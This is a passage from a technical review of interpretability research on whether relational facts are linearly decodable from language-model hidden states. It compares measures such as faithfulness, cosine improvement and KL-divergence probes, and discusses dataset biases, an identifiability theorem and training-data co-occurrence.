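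Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, doubled BATS to 100 pairs per relation, with extra pairs where a word has several valid answers. They tested GloVe, an older set of word vectors, and two neural models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. Instead of predicting the object from the subject, they looked for two matrices, L and R, such that

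L s + R o = 0

for every true pair, while the result for every false pair has a length of at least 1. Their error is the average squared length that remains for the true pairs, so zero is perfect. It was zero for word forms in all three models. For encyclopedic relations it was between 0.45 and 0.47, and for dictionary relations between 0.81 and 0.92. The relation between parts and wholes, in which most words have several partners, had an error above 1 in every model.

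Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that relations with several answers per subject are harder to encode linearly. For this measure, some simple algebra explains why. Suppose the true pairs include India–Hindi, India–English and Britain–English. Each gives an equation:

L(India) + R(Hindi) = 0

L(India) + R(English) = 0

L(Britain) + R(English) = 0

Adding the first and third and subtracting the second leaves

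L(Britain) + R(Hindi) = 0

The matrices must therefore represent Hindi as a language of Britain, whatever vectors the model assigns to these words. This problem occurs whenever subjects share some answers but not others, and it can be avoided only by accepting some error on the true pairs.

The algebra also weakens the result for word forms. With about 100 words on each side and vectors of at least 300 dimensions, a matrix with zero error exists for nearly any one-to-one pairing, even between random vectors. The study scored its matrices on the same pairs used to fit them, so its scores cannot distinguish structure in the model from a fit that would exist anyway. The GPT-J experiment is better evidence that word-form relations are linear, because it tested the maps on new words.

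Relations with several valid answers pose a different problem for an LRE, which only has to produce one of them. Hernandez and colleagues list one colour for each fruit. If GPT-J gives another correct colour, they mark it wrong and drop the fruit from the test. This shrinks the sample but doesn't directly lower faithfulness, which compares the LRE's output with the model's own answer. If a study instead scores the LRE against the listed answer, a valid alternative counts as a failure.

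### One map or many?

So far each relation has had its own map. Christ and colleagues asked whether these maps are really separate. Working mainly with GPT-J, they tried to replace all 47 relation matrices, which contain about 788 million numbers in total, with one small network.

Their tensor network takes a vector for the relation and produces that relation's map. It does this by squeezing the subject, relation and object vectors, each with 4,096 coordinates, into much shorter ones, and combining these through a small shared table of weights. If the short vectors have 100, 8 and 100 coordinates, the count is

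4,096 × (100 + 8 + 100) + 100 × 8 × 100 = 931,968

or less than an eight-hundredth of the original. Networks with under a million parameters reproduced the facts more accurately than maps estimated from eight examples. They also did better than low-rank maps trained separately for each relation. However, the networks had trained on the true answers, so this comparison mainly shows how compactly they could store them.

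In a harder test, on new subjects, Christ and colleagues extended the dataset to 79 relations and held back a quarter of the pairs. The network generalised only a little. Its average agreement with the true object was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the most common answer in each relation. It beat that guess in 49 relations, tied in eight and did worse in 22.

To find out why the maps compress so well, they applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation, a test they call cross-evaluation. If the map for "the country this city is in" worked only on cities, it would score close to zero on landmarks and foods. On the original 47 relations, most maps worked best on their own subjects, but several scored above 0.7 on another relation's subjects.

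The extended set, designed to include overlapping relations, showed clear blocks. Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a personal characteristic and a university degree were largely interchangeable, with scores around 0.65. The occupation map even did better on characteristics than the map fitted to them. Maps for the inside and outside colours of fruit were also interchangeable, although both were poor, at about 0.3. Another block contained country relations, including the countries of landmarks and of languages.

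Some overlaps reflected spelling rather than meaning. The map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because "greatest" and "great" begin the same way. Another block contained relations whose answer tends to appear in the subject's name, such as the mathematician a theorem is named after. A single map that copies part of its input can handle all of these.

Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country of X" or "gender of X", more than distinct relations. On this view, the same map can read out the country of a city and the country of a dish, because both subject representations contain information about a country.

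This explains the compression well, but not completely. The gender results are weak support because a map that picks between two answers at random scores about 0.5. Some expected blocks also didn't appear. The gender maps split into one group for roles and another for people's names, and the maps for age-related relations didn't transfer to each other at all.

Capitals and largest cities are a useful test, because a map that only extracted "city of this country" couldn't distinguish them. The maps that Rohweder and colleagues fitted in OLMo could do so to some extent. The constant b seemed to determine whether the output was the capital or the largest city, while the part that depends on the country could come from either map. That part wasn't fully interchangeable, though. When it came from a map for currencies, the number of correct capitals fell from 12 to six out of 22. Property extraction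 therefore seems to be a better description of W than of the complete map.

Christ and colleagues also had the network generate maps for relations it had never seen. It beat guessing the most common answer in 15 of 20 held-out relations, but did well only when the training set included a similar relation. Arithmetic was the exception. After training on relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 13", the network produced maps for unseen sums and differences that were right 96% of the time. Numbers have a regular structure from which the network can infer missing maps, whereas the maps for currencies and instruments are of little help in producing one for chief executives.

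### How datasets distort the scores

A linear map can score well for reasons that have little to do with the relation, such as many university names sharing a first token. OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people, or 59%. A map that returned "University" for everyone would therefore match the model 59% of the time, which is the faithfulness that Rohweder and colleagues report. Their map may do more than this, but the score isn't evidence that it does.

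They also calculated how many of a relation's answers share a first token with another answer. The proportion exceeds a quarter in six of the 47 relations and is highest for mothers (61%) and fathers (58%). These two relations are still among the least linear, so shared first tokens don't guarantee a high score. A relation is more likely to score high when a large share of its answers start with the same token.

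The same thing can happen with complete answers. *BEAR* (2024), a paper on benchmarks for relational knowledge, found that "Antarctica" is the answer for 72% of the places in T-REx's continent relation, so someone who knows nothing about a place can guess Antarctica and usually be right. The 47-relation set has a similar relation, with 947 landmarks and only five continents. If its answers are as skewed, GPT-J's faithfulness of 0.56 would be unimpressive, and even OLMo's 0.92 would have to be compared with a high baseline. This is why the gap between Christ and colleagues' 0.42 and 0.30 is more informative than the 0.42 alone.

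Scores also drop because many people in the dataset are obscure, and the model may associate their names with someone or something better known. Rohweder and colleagues decoded OLMo's representations of individual subjects into tokens, using a readout that doesn't depend on the relation. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token was the beginning of "whistleblower" or a similar word, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen offers whistleblowing services. For the comedian and actor Barry Sobel, the tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel better. For the star rho01 Cnc, whose name refers to the constellation Cancer, they included "machining" and "manufacturing", since CNC is also a term for computer-controlled machine tools.

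If the representation describes the wrong entity, even a perfect map will give the wrong answer. The effect on faithfulness is harder to predict, because the full model might make the same mistake and still agree with the map, or it might use the rest of the name to recover. The low scores for star constellations (0.41 in GPT-J and 0.47 in OLMo) could therefore reflect confusing names as well as a relation that is hard to read linearly.

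Only 13 of the original 47 relations met the stricter requirements in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026). Each relation needed at least five distinct answers and at least five subjects for each answer. Answers with the same first token counted as one. A relation like "company CEO" can't meet this requirement, because nearly every company has a different CEO.

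The table brings together scores from the different studies. Rows with different measures aren't directly comparable.

| Relation or set | Measure | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | Faithfulness | GPT-J | 0.98 | Hernandez and colleagues |
| Country's capital | Faithfulness | GPT-J / OLMo 3 7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | Hernandez and colleagues / Rohweder and colleagues |
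| Person's sport | Faithfulness | GPT-J / OLMo 3 7B | 0.76 / 0.95 | same |
| Person's university | Faithfulness | GPT-J / OLMo 3 7B | 0.64 / 0.59 | same |
| Landmark's country | Faithfulness | GPT-J / OLMo 3 7B | 0.36 / 0.80 | same |
| Person's father | Faithfulness | GPT-J / OLMo 3 7B | 0.07 / 0.07 | same |
| Company's chief executive | Faithfulness | GPT-J / OLMo 3 7B | 0.06 / 0.05 | same |
| BATS word forms / other relations | Faithfulness, affine map | GPT-J | 0.95 / 0.61 | *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* |
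| BATS encyclopedic / dictionary relations | Approximation error (0 is best) | ModernBERT | 0.45 / 0.84 | Nedumpozhimana and colleagues |
| 79 relations, new subjects | Agreement with true object | GPT-J | 0.42 (guess: 0.30) | Christ and colleagues |
| T-REx relations, known facts | Agreement with true object, trained map | Three Llama and Qwen models | 0.53–0.55 (guess: 0.14–0.18) | Ravfogel and colleagues |

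## Do different measures of linearity agree?

The relation between companies and their chief executives has a faithfulness of 0.06 in GPT-J, but Lu and colleagues report a cosine improvement of 0.62 for it. For stars and their constellations, the two scores are 0.41 and 0.92. The difference in models explains some of the gap, but the scores also measure different things. A map's output can point in roughly the right direction without predicting the right token.

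### Cosine improvement

Lu and colleagues introduced cosine improvement in a study of when models make up answers. They gave four models a question followed by its correct answer, such as "What instrument does Miles Davis play? trumpet". The subject vector s is the average hidden state of the "Miles Davis" tokens at a layer halfway through the model. The object vector o is the average hidden state of the "trumpet" tokens at a layer near the end. They used the same two layers for every relation, which are layers 16 and 30 in a 32-layer model.

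Lu and colleagues then fitted an affine map on three-quarters of each relation's pairs by minimising

sum of |oᵢ − (W sᵢ + b)|² + λ |W|²

The first term is the squared error, and the second penalizes large entries in W, with λ = 1. This method is called ridge regression. If the vectors have 4,096 coordinates, each output coordinate depends on 4,097 unknown numbers, but the largest relation in the dataset has only about 750 training pairs. Without the penalty, infinitely many maps would fit those pairs perfectly, and most would do badly on new subjects.

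Without a penalty, the usual choice is the perfect fit with the smallest coefficients. Compared with this fit, ridge regression cut the average squared error on held-out pairs by 62–84% across the four models. It also made the ranking of relations more stable. When Lu and colleagues repeated the split 20 times, the average correlation between rankings was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.92–0.98 without it.

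The score is an average over the held-out pairs:

cosine improvement = mean of [cos(W s + b, o) − cos(s, o)]

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the score measures how much the map improves alignment with the target over using no map. The target is the representation of the correct answer, even if the model would have answered differently, whereas faithfulness uses the model's own top token.

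The two measures still rank relations similarly. Across 28 relations, the correlation between cosine improvement and faithfulness was between 0.86 and 0.90 in each of the four models. However, Lu and colleagues computed faithfulness with a second regression map, from the subject representation to the model's state just before the answer, instead of with the Jacobian. The correlation therefore shows that two ways of scoring regression maps agree, but not whether regression agrees with the Jacobian.

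Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained, so the measures can disagree considerably about a single relation. For example, suppose a relation has two possible answers with vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), and every subject vector has a cosine of 0 with its answer. A map that ignores the subject and always returns the average, (10, 0), has a cosine of 0.995 with both answers. Its cosine improvement is therefore 0.995, although its output doesn't distinguish between the answers.

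Real answers of one type may well share a direction in this way, since people's names all have something in common. Part of the 0.62 for chief executives could come from pointing in the direction that names share. Faithfulness has a similar weakness when one answer is much more common than the others, but its baseline is easy to calculate. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, always giving the most common token scored about 0.20, while the maps averaged between 0.53 and 0.56.

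### Matching the whole distribution

A model might give "past" a probability of 0.9 or 0.4, and in either case it could be the top answer. Faithfulness treats the two the same. Valer and colleagues set a stricter test, in which a linear probe has to reproduce the probabilities as well. For a question q and a fixed set of answers, the condition is that every answer y has a vector w_y and a number b_y such that

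p(y | s, q) = exp(w_y · f(s) + b_y) / sum over all answers y′ of exp(w_y′ · f(s) + b_y′)

The left side is the model's probability for y given both the text s and the question, counting only the listed answers. On the right, f(s) is the hidden state for the text alone. The weak version of the test only requires the probe and the model to agree on the most likely answer.

An exact affine map implies this condition. If W f(s) + b equaled the model's final state, its dot product with each answer's decoding vector g(y) would give the right scores, so the probe could use w_y = Wᵀ g(y). The reverse doesn't hold, because a probe that separates "past", "present" and "future" needs only three vectors and can be perfect even if no affine map predicts the rest of the final state.

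Valer and colleagues trained the probe to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL = sum over answers of p(y) × log [p(y) / probe's probability for y]

The divergence is zero only if the model's and the probe's distributions are identical. If the model's probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and the probe's are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the top answers match but the divergence is 0.24.

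The condition is trivially easy to meet when a model answers the same way every time, because the probe can set every w_y to zero and let b_y do the work. Valer and colleagues detect this with a collapse score:

collapse = 1 − H(average distribution) + average of H(each distribution)

H is entropy, scaled so that 0 means complete certainty and 1 means all answers are equally likely. If the model gives the same distribution for every text, the two entropies cancel and the score is 1. If it is certain every time and gives each answer equally often, the score is 0.

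They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four attributes: the language of a sentence, its tense, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. These are attributes of whole sentences, not facts about entities. For example, judging that "The capital city of Laos is Vienna" is false is a different task from recovering "Vientiane" from the representation of "Laos". The results are therefore better evidence about the method than about factual relations.

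The table gives results from the middle layer of each model. F1 measures how accurately the model's top answer is predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1, and penalises both false alarms and misses. The figures in brackets are for probes trained on shuffled data, which pairs each sentence's hidden state with another sentence's answer.

| Attribute | Possible answers | Llama F1 | Llama KL | Gemma F1 | Gemma KL |
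|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20 | 0.98 (0.05) | 0.06 | 0.62 (0.13) | 2.19 |
| Tense | 3 | 0.95 (0.36) | 0.02 | 0.95 (0.30) | 0.23 |
| Subjectivity | 2 | 0.88 (0.47) | 0.10 | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.26 |
| Truthfulness | 2 | 0.94 (0.49) | 0.04 | 0.90 (0.47) | 0.42 |

We can conclude little from Gemma's result for subjectivity, because its collapse score was 0.91. For truthfulness, the probe predicted Gemma's top answer almost as well as Llama's, but the KL divergence was about ten times as high for Gemma, so the strict and weak versions need separate scores.

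F1 and divergence also disagreed within one model. A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, was trained only on Llama's top answers. It predicted the language of a sentence as well as the KL probe did, with an F1 of 0.98, but its divergence was 0.79, compared with 0.06 for the KL probe.

Linearity also doesn't require the model to be right. Llama was slightly worse at recognising opinions than a baseline that always gives the more common answer (0.63 against 0.64), yet the probe predicted Llama's answers with an F1 of 0.88.

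### What the Jacobian missed

Valer and colleagues also adapted the Jacobian method to these four attributes. It came close to the KL probe only on truthfulness, where it was slightly worse for Llama and slightly better for Gemma (0.92 against 0.90). On tense in Gemma, the Jacobian map had an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.95 for the probe. The probe's high score shows that a linear readout of Gemma's answers about tense exists, so the Jacobian method scored low because it failed to find that readout.

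The comparison was uneven, though. The Jacobian map used five examples per attribute, while the probe trained on at least 6,000 sentences. The two methods also needed different prompts, and with the Jacobian's prompt Gemma was strongly biased towards answering "Arabic" or "Swahili" when asked for a language. Valer and colleagues tried values of β up to 5.0, and 5.0 was the best value in four of the eight cases, so a larger β might have done better.

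High scores from the Jacobian method are good evidence of linear structure, but low scores, such as those for the father and chief executive relations, are weak evidence against it.

### Does the wording matter?

If linearity were a property of the relation itself, rephrasing the question should make little difference. Valer and colleagues asked what language a sentence was in, putting the question in English, Italian, Spanish and Chinese. Llama's F1 was between 0.95 and 0.98 in English, Spanish and Chinese, but 0.90 in Italian. Gemma's was 0.62 in English and 0.65 in Chinese, but 0.51 in both Italian and Spanish.

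For truthfulness, changing the answer words from "True" and "False" to "Valid" and "Invalid" or "Yes" and "No" moved the middle-layer F1 by no more than 0.02 in either model. Gemma's scores varied much more in earlier layers.

Llama's results are about as stable as GPT-J's when Hernandez and colleagues varied the wording for capitals. But each set of answer words needs its own probe vectors, so the test shows that each of several phrasings is linear, but not that one map works for all of them.

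### One direction per answer

The maps so far go from subject to answer. In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) invert the map to get a direction for each answer, such as "located in France", which they call a linear relational concept. Like the *linear-relational* library, they compute W† (o − b) from the model's derivatives, then average it over the training examples with that answer and rescale it to length 1. They classify Lyon by taking the dot product of its representation with each country's direction and choosing the country with the largest result.

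They no longer had to predict a token, so they could read the object from an earlier layer and use all its tokens. In Llama 2 7B, using all the object's tokens at layer 21 gave an average accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the first token at the final layer. So even when the method starts from derivatives, the score depends on which hidden state represents the object.

Chanin and colleagues compared their directions with those from a support vector machine and from averaging the representations of subjects that share an answer. Their causality test replaces the old answer's direction with the new one's at every layer. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one, which is easier than making the new answer the top token.

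| Method | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Llama 2 7B: causality | GPT-J: accuracy | GPT-J: causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relational concept | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Averaging | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The advantage in accuracy wasn't statistically significant in GPT-J, but the advantage in causality was significant in both models.

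One result puzzled them. When they estimated W and b from a single example, accuracy was 0.69 if that example had a different answer from the concept, and only 0.31 if it had the same answer. They suspect that a different answer has a regularising effect, but the algebra suggests a simpler reason. With one example (s₀, o₀), b equals o₀ − W s₀, so

W† (o − b) = W† (o − o₀) + W† W s₀

If the example has the same answer, o and o₀ are nearly equal, so the first term is close to zero. The rest is a filtered copy of one subject and contains nothing that distinguishes France from other countries.

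An accuracy of 0.81 is not comparable with a faithfulness of 0.81, because the classifier only has to choose among the relation's known answers. It can't output an answer it has no direction for, so the method can't test one-to-one relations such as country capitals, where a new subject always has a new answer, and Chanin and colleagues dropped eight of the 47 relations.

The two scores also change differently across layers. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose until about layer 19, while causality was highest in the earliest layers tested. Hernandez and colleagues found a similar tension between faithfulness and causality, so choosing one layer for each relation favours one score over the other.

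| Measure | What the map has to reproduce | How researchers obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The model's top token, out of the whole vocabulary | Derivatives at eight examples |
| Cosine improvement | The direction of the correct answer's hidden state | Ridge regression on three-quarters of the pairs |
| KL divergence | The model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers | A probe trained on 80% of the texts |
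| Concept accuracy | The correct answer, out of those seen in training | Inverted derivatives, usually at 20 examples |

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Two of these measures rely on training, and a long-standing objection is that a probe may give the right answer because it learned the task from its training data. Its accuracy would then reflect what the probe learned more than what the model represents.

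*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) showed that a probe can reach high accuracy by memorising which tag goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. These tags have nothing to do with language, so a probe can only learn them by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

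A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech but only 71.2% on random tags. This is a good argument for linear probes, although scoring 71.2% on random tags still requires a lot of memorising.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used control tasks to check that its probes did more than recognise where in a chain of reasoning a hidden state came from. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped sharply when the hidden states came from an untrained model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representations as well as the probe, so it doesn't measure only how much the probe can memorise.

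Valer and colleagues' shuffled data serve a related purpose. A probe trained on mismatched pairs can learn how common each answer is but not which text it belongs to, so its scores show how well a probe can do using answer frequencies alone.

For relational facts, the simplest protection against memorisation is to test on new subjects. Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words appear in training and testing. If all the test subjects are new, memorised pairs don't help, and a probe for random labels can do no better than chance. Lu and colleagues held out a quarter of the pairs for testing, and Chanin and colleagues held out about half.

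Testing a probe on held-out subjects doesn't rule out every shortcut. Chanin and colleagues note that GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood. A probe could use the same surname cue and succeed on people outside its training set. The hidden state would contain the information, but as a guess based on the surname rather than a stored fact.

The derivative-based map of Hernandez and colleagues needs no training. Researchers still choose the layer, β and the rank by looking at scores, but tuning three settings leaves far less room for learning a task than fitting millions of coefficients does. However, the results for tense suggest that the method can miss structure that a trained probe finds.

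Even a probe that passes these checks may have found a direction the model doesn't use. In GPT-J, the support vector machine was nearly as accurate as the derivative-based directions but worse at changing the model's answer, probably because it had picked up some features that correlate with the answer but don't cause it.

### The all-or-none theorem

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that, under certain conditions, if a relation is linear in one model, it is linear in every model with the same outputs. Outside those conditions, even if all the measures agreed that a relation is linear in one model, this could be an accident of how that model arranges its hidden states. Many different arrangements give exactly the same outputs, so a second model could behave identically and might have no linear map.

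They describe a language model by two functions. The first, f, turns a text into a final hidden state, and the second, g, gives each token its decoding vector. A token's score is the dot product f(x) · g(y), and the scores determine the probabilities. Now take any invertible matrix A and change both functions:

f̃(x) = A f(x)

g̃(y) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹ g(y)

The two changes cancel in the dot product, so every probability stays the same. The hidden states are different, but a linear relation survives. If f(s, q) = W f(s) + b, where f(s, q) is the state after the text and the question, then

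f̃(s, q) = A W A⁻¹ f̃(s) + A b

This is again an affine map, with a new matrix and a new constant.

It is harder to show that models with equal outputs can differ only by a linear transformation. Earlier work had proved this for models of the same width whose hidden states and decoding vectors fill the whole space. Marconato and colleagues dropped both requirements and showed that the two models must still be linear transformations of each other in the part of the hidden state that affects token scores. If a direction in the hidden state never affects any token's score, it can be distorted in any way in the second model, including non-linearly.

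By the theorem, if a relation is linear within the part of one model's hidden state that affects the output, it is also linear within that part in every other model with the same vocabulary and next-token probabilities. The same is true of the strict form of linear probing.

This supports treating linearity as a property of what a model learned rather than of the coordinates that represent it. If two models assign the same probabilities to every continuation of every text, starting their training from different random weights can't make a relation linear in one and non-linear in the other.

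But the conditions require the probabilities to be exactly equal for every possible text, and real models never achieve this. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal probabilities need not give nearly equal structure. They constructed pairs of models with arbitrarily small KL divergence between them, but whose hidden states are far from being linear transformations of each other.

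Two models can be close in KL divergence and still have different representations, because KL divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely tokens. Both might give "Paris" a probability of 0.999999, while one makes "Lyon" far more likely than "Tokyo" and the other does the reverse. The divergence is tiny, but the ratios between the probabilities of unlikely tokens help determine the geometry of the hidden states. Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar effect in trained image classifiers, some of which performed equally well with quite different representations. They also defined another distance, based on how log-probabilities vary, and proved that models close by that measure have similar representations. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure.

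The theorem also concerns the final hidden state, because only that state feeds directly into the token scores. Most studies of relational facts use the subject's representation from a middle layer. Two models with identical outputs could carry out the computation in different layers, so one might have a linear map from layer 10 and the other might not.

Marconato and colleagues note that researchers often observe the parallel steps behind word-vector arithmetic, even in forms that the theorem doesn't guarantee. They suggest that the choice of dimensions, the architecture or the training algorithm may favour such arrangements. If so, some of the linearity in trained models comes from how the models are built and trained, in addition to what they learn.

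Where the theorem applies, two models with the same outputs but different weights are linear for the same relations, yet the same fine-tuning could erase a fact from one and not the other.

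## Why are some relations linear and others not?

Training seems to favour linear structure in general. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues) showed in a simplified mathematical model that next-token prediction and gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights, together promote linear representations of concepts. But that tendency should apply to the relation between a company and its chief executive as much as to the relation between a country and its capital, so something else must explain the difference between them.

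One explanation is that a relation becomes linear if its subjects and objects often appear together in the training data. Another is that a relation is linear if its answer stands out in the subject representation before the relation is queried. A third is that the model stores a subject's attributes by adding up their vectors, so a linear map can extract each one.

### How often subject and object appear together

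Merullo and colleagues tested the exposure explanation by counting words in the training text of GPT-J, OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B. They used 24 factual relations from the 47-relation dataset, leaving out the landmark-to-continent relation because 74% of its answers are Antarctica.

OLMo's developers released its training text and tools for reconstructing the order in which the model processed it, so researchers can count how often two names had appeared together by any point in training. Merullo and colleagues searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, the block of text that a model processes at once. In their illustration, "Miles Davis" and "trumpet" co-occur 2,128 times. Not all of those sequences will state that Davis played the trumpet, but earlier research had found co-occurrence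 to be a good proxy for mentions of a fact. For GPT-J, they had to count within whole documents instead, but this made little difference when they compared the two methods on OLMo.

They then fitted a linear map for each relation at eight points in OLMo's training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. Causality correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object occur together, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency. So how often Miles Davis and trumpets appear together in the training data matters more than how often either one appears.

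Causality was nearly perfect, with a mean above 0.9, when the average number of co-occurrences exceeded 1,097 for GPT-J, 1,998 for OLMo-7B and 4,447 for OLMo-1B. (The paper's abstract gives the first two numbers in the opposite order.) These thresholds are approximate. They equal e to the power of 7.0, 7.6 and 8.4, which suggests that they come from a logarithmic scale with steps of at least 0.1, and a step of 0.1 changes the count by about 10%. The smallest model needed the most exposure, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to draw conclusions about the effect of size.

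The cutoff of 0.9 may also be easier to reach than it seems. Merullo and colleagues separately report "hard causality", which requires the new answer to become the top token, so their main score presumably uses a looser criterion. That score may not be comparable with the average of 0.81 that Hernandez and colleagues reported for GPT-J.

The checkpoints help separate the effect of exposure from that of the amount of training. After 41 billion tokens, OLMo had read only about a fiftieth of its training text, but relations that had already passed the threshold were very likely to have high causality. Among the relations that Merullo and colleagues highlight, the largest city of a country ended with the highest causality, followed by currency, company headquarters, chief executive and constellation. Causality therefore seems to depend on the number of co-occurrences rather than their share of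 the text, since 2,000 co-occurrences are a far larger share of 41 billion tokens than of 2 trillion.

However, the relations that pass the threshold early aren't a random selection. Relations about countries are common in any large collection of text, and they could be linear for some other reason. Linearity also becomes very likely at the threshold, but Merullo and colleagues note that linear representations can form below it.

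Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link in OLMo 3 7B. Across their 28 relations, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence, 0.57 with object frequency and only 0.14 with subject frequency. Object frequency was a stronger predictor than co-occurrence here, whereas it was the weakest predictor for Merullo and colleagues. This could be because Rohweder's team measured faithfulness instead of causality, counted names anywhere in the same document, or included relations about first names and Pokémon. With so few relations, the difference between 0.46 and 0.57 could also be due to chance.

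### Estimating frequency from linearity

If frequency and linearity are so closely linked, linearity might reveal how often a name appears in a model's training text, even when the developer keeps that text secret. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees. For a prompt such as "John Lennon is a lead singer of", the forest's inputs were the language model's log-probability for the correct answer, its accuracy on the prompt, and linearity scores including faithfulness and causality. The forest then estimated how often "The Beatles" appeared in the training text, either overall or together with "John Lennon". The researchers always tested the forest on a relation that it hadn't trained on.

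For object counts in OLMo-7B, the average error was a factor of about 8, compared with about 67 without the linearity scores. Hard causality was by far the most useful input.

They also trained the forest on one model and tested it on the other, after adjusting for how much text each model was trained on. The table shows the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true count.

| Count to estimate | Tested on | With linearity scores | Log-probability and accuracy only | Always guessing the average |
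|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-J | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Object | OLMo-7B | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Subject and object together | GPT-J | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Subject and object together | OLMo-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Linearity clearly helps the forest predict object counts in GPT-J, but for co-occurrence in OLMo-7B it barely improves on guessing the average. Co-occurrence had the strongest correlation with causality (0.82), but that correlation compares averages for whole relations, while the forest has to estimate the count for a single pair. Most pairs also have counts close to the average, which makes guessing the average hard to beat.

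The forest's individual estimates varied widely in accuracy. For Menangle Park, a place in Australia, it estimated that "Australia" appeared 2,986,989 times in GPT-J's training text, and the true count was 3,582,602. It did much worse on Arcturus, a star in Boötes, where it estimated that the constellation's name appeared 974,550 times and the true count was 2,817. Prince William and Prince Harry have the same mother, so the forest should have given the same estimate for both. Her name appeared 27,094 times, but the forest estimated 5,826 from William's scores and 131 from Harry's.

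Errors this large make the method too crude for checking whether a particular fact was in the training text. An earlier workshop version, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, calls the signal "weak but significant", which seems about right.

### What stands out about a subject

Rohweder and colleagues looked for the explanation inside the model. They suspected that a linear map for "plays the sport of" works because basketball is already prominent in the representation of LeBron James, whether or not the prompt mentions sport. To test this, they needed to read out which attributes are prominent in a subject's representation without specifying the relation.

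Their method, the entity lens, starts from the neutral prompt "{} is known for". They insert eight or so reference entities of the same type as the subject, such as other countries if the subject is a country, and compute the Jacobian Jᵢ for each one, as in the LRE. For a new subject with representation s, the lens is

lens(s) = mean of [Jᵢ (s − sᵢ)]

Subtracting the reference representation sᵢ removes what the subject shares with others of its type. For Russia, "Europe" should become less prominent, because it also fits Spain and Italy, while "vodka" and "Kremlin" should remain. Decoding the result ranks every token in the vocabulary. Rohweder and colleagues then looked up the rank of the model's answer to a normal prompt for the capital, the sport or the father.

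In OLMo 3 7B, the median rank was about 7 for a country's capital, 17 for an athlete's sport, and about 32,000 for a company's chief executive. Across the 28 relations, this score has the 0.74 rank correlation with LRE faithfulness mentioned earlier, although the lens used no examples of any relation. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linear decodability depends largely on what a subject representation contains, and less on which relation one decodes.

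They checked several other explanations. Common answers might be easier for both methods, so they estimated how probable each answer is after generic text. This probability had almost no correlation with faithfulness (−0.11), and controlling for it left the lens correlation at 0.76. Also controlling for the number of subjects that share an answer raised it to 0.78. Eleven of the relations are about people, but the correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out any one type of subject.

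The lens and the LRE both rely on Jacobians of the same network, so they could succeed and fail on the same relations for technical reasons. Rohweder and colleagues also ran a better test of prominence, which uses no derivatives. They had the model write freely after prompts such as "{} is best known for" and checked whether it mentioned the correct object. It named a city's country 96% of the time but a person's father only 11% of the time. They compared these figures with the lens, not the LRE, but their published scores for the 14 relations in this test imply a rank correlation of about 0.70 between free mentions and LRE faithfulness. This supports the prominence explanation without relying on the lens.

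### How much the lens depends on its settings

The choice of reference entities can make the lens fail. Rohweder and colleagues tested it on 61 French speakers, with their native language as the answer. "French" had a median rank of 47 when the reference entities were people who spoke other languages, but its rank fell to 665 when all eight were French speakers, because the subtraction removed the information the researchers were looking for. A simpler version without the subtraction didn't have this problem, and its overall correlation with faithfulness was similar, at 0.77.

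The prompt's wording also matters. In Qwen3 8B, the original neutral prompt gave a correlation of 0.34. Adding a line break before it raised the correlation to 0.66, apparently because representations at the start of a text are unusually large. Across seven models, four of them with the added line break, the correlation ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.74 in OLMo 3. In Qwen3 8B, decoding the subject representation directly, without a Jacobian, predicted faithfulness better than the lens did, with a correlation of 0.79.

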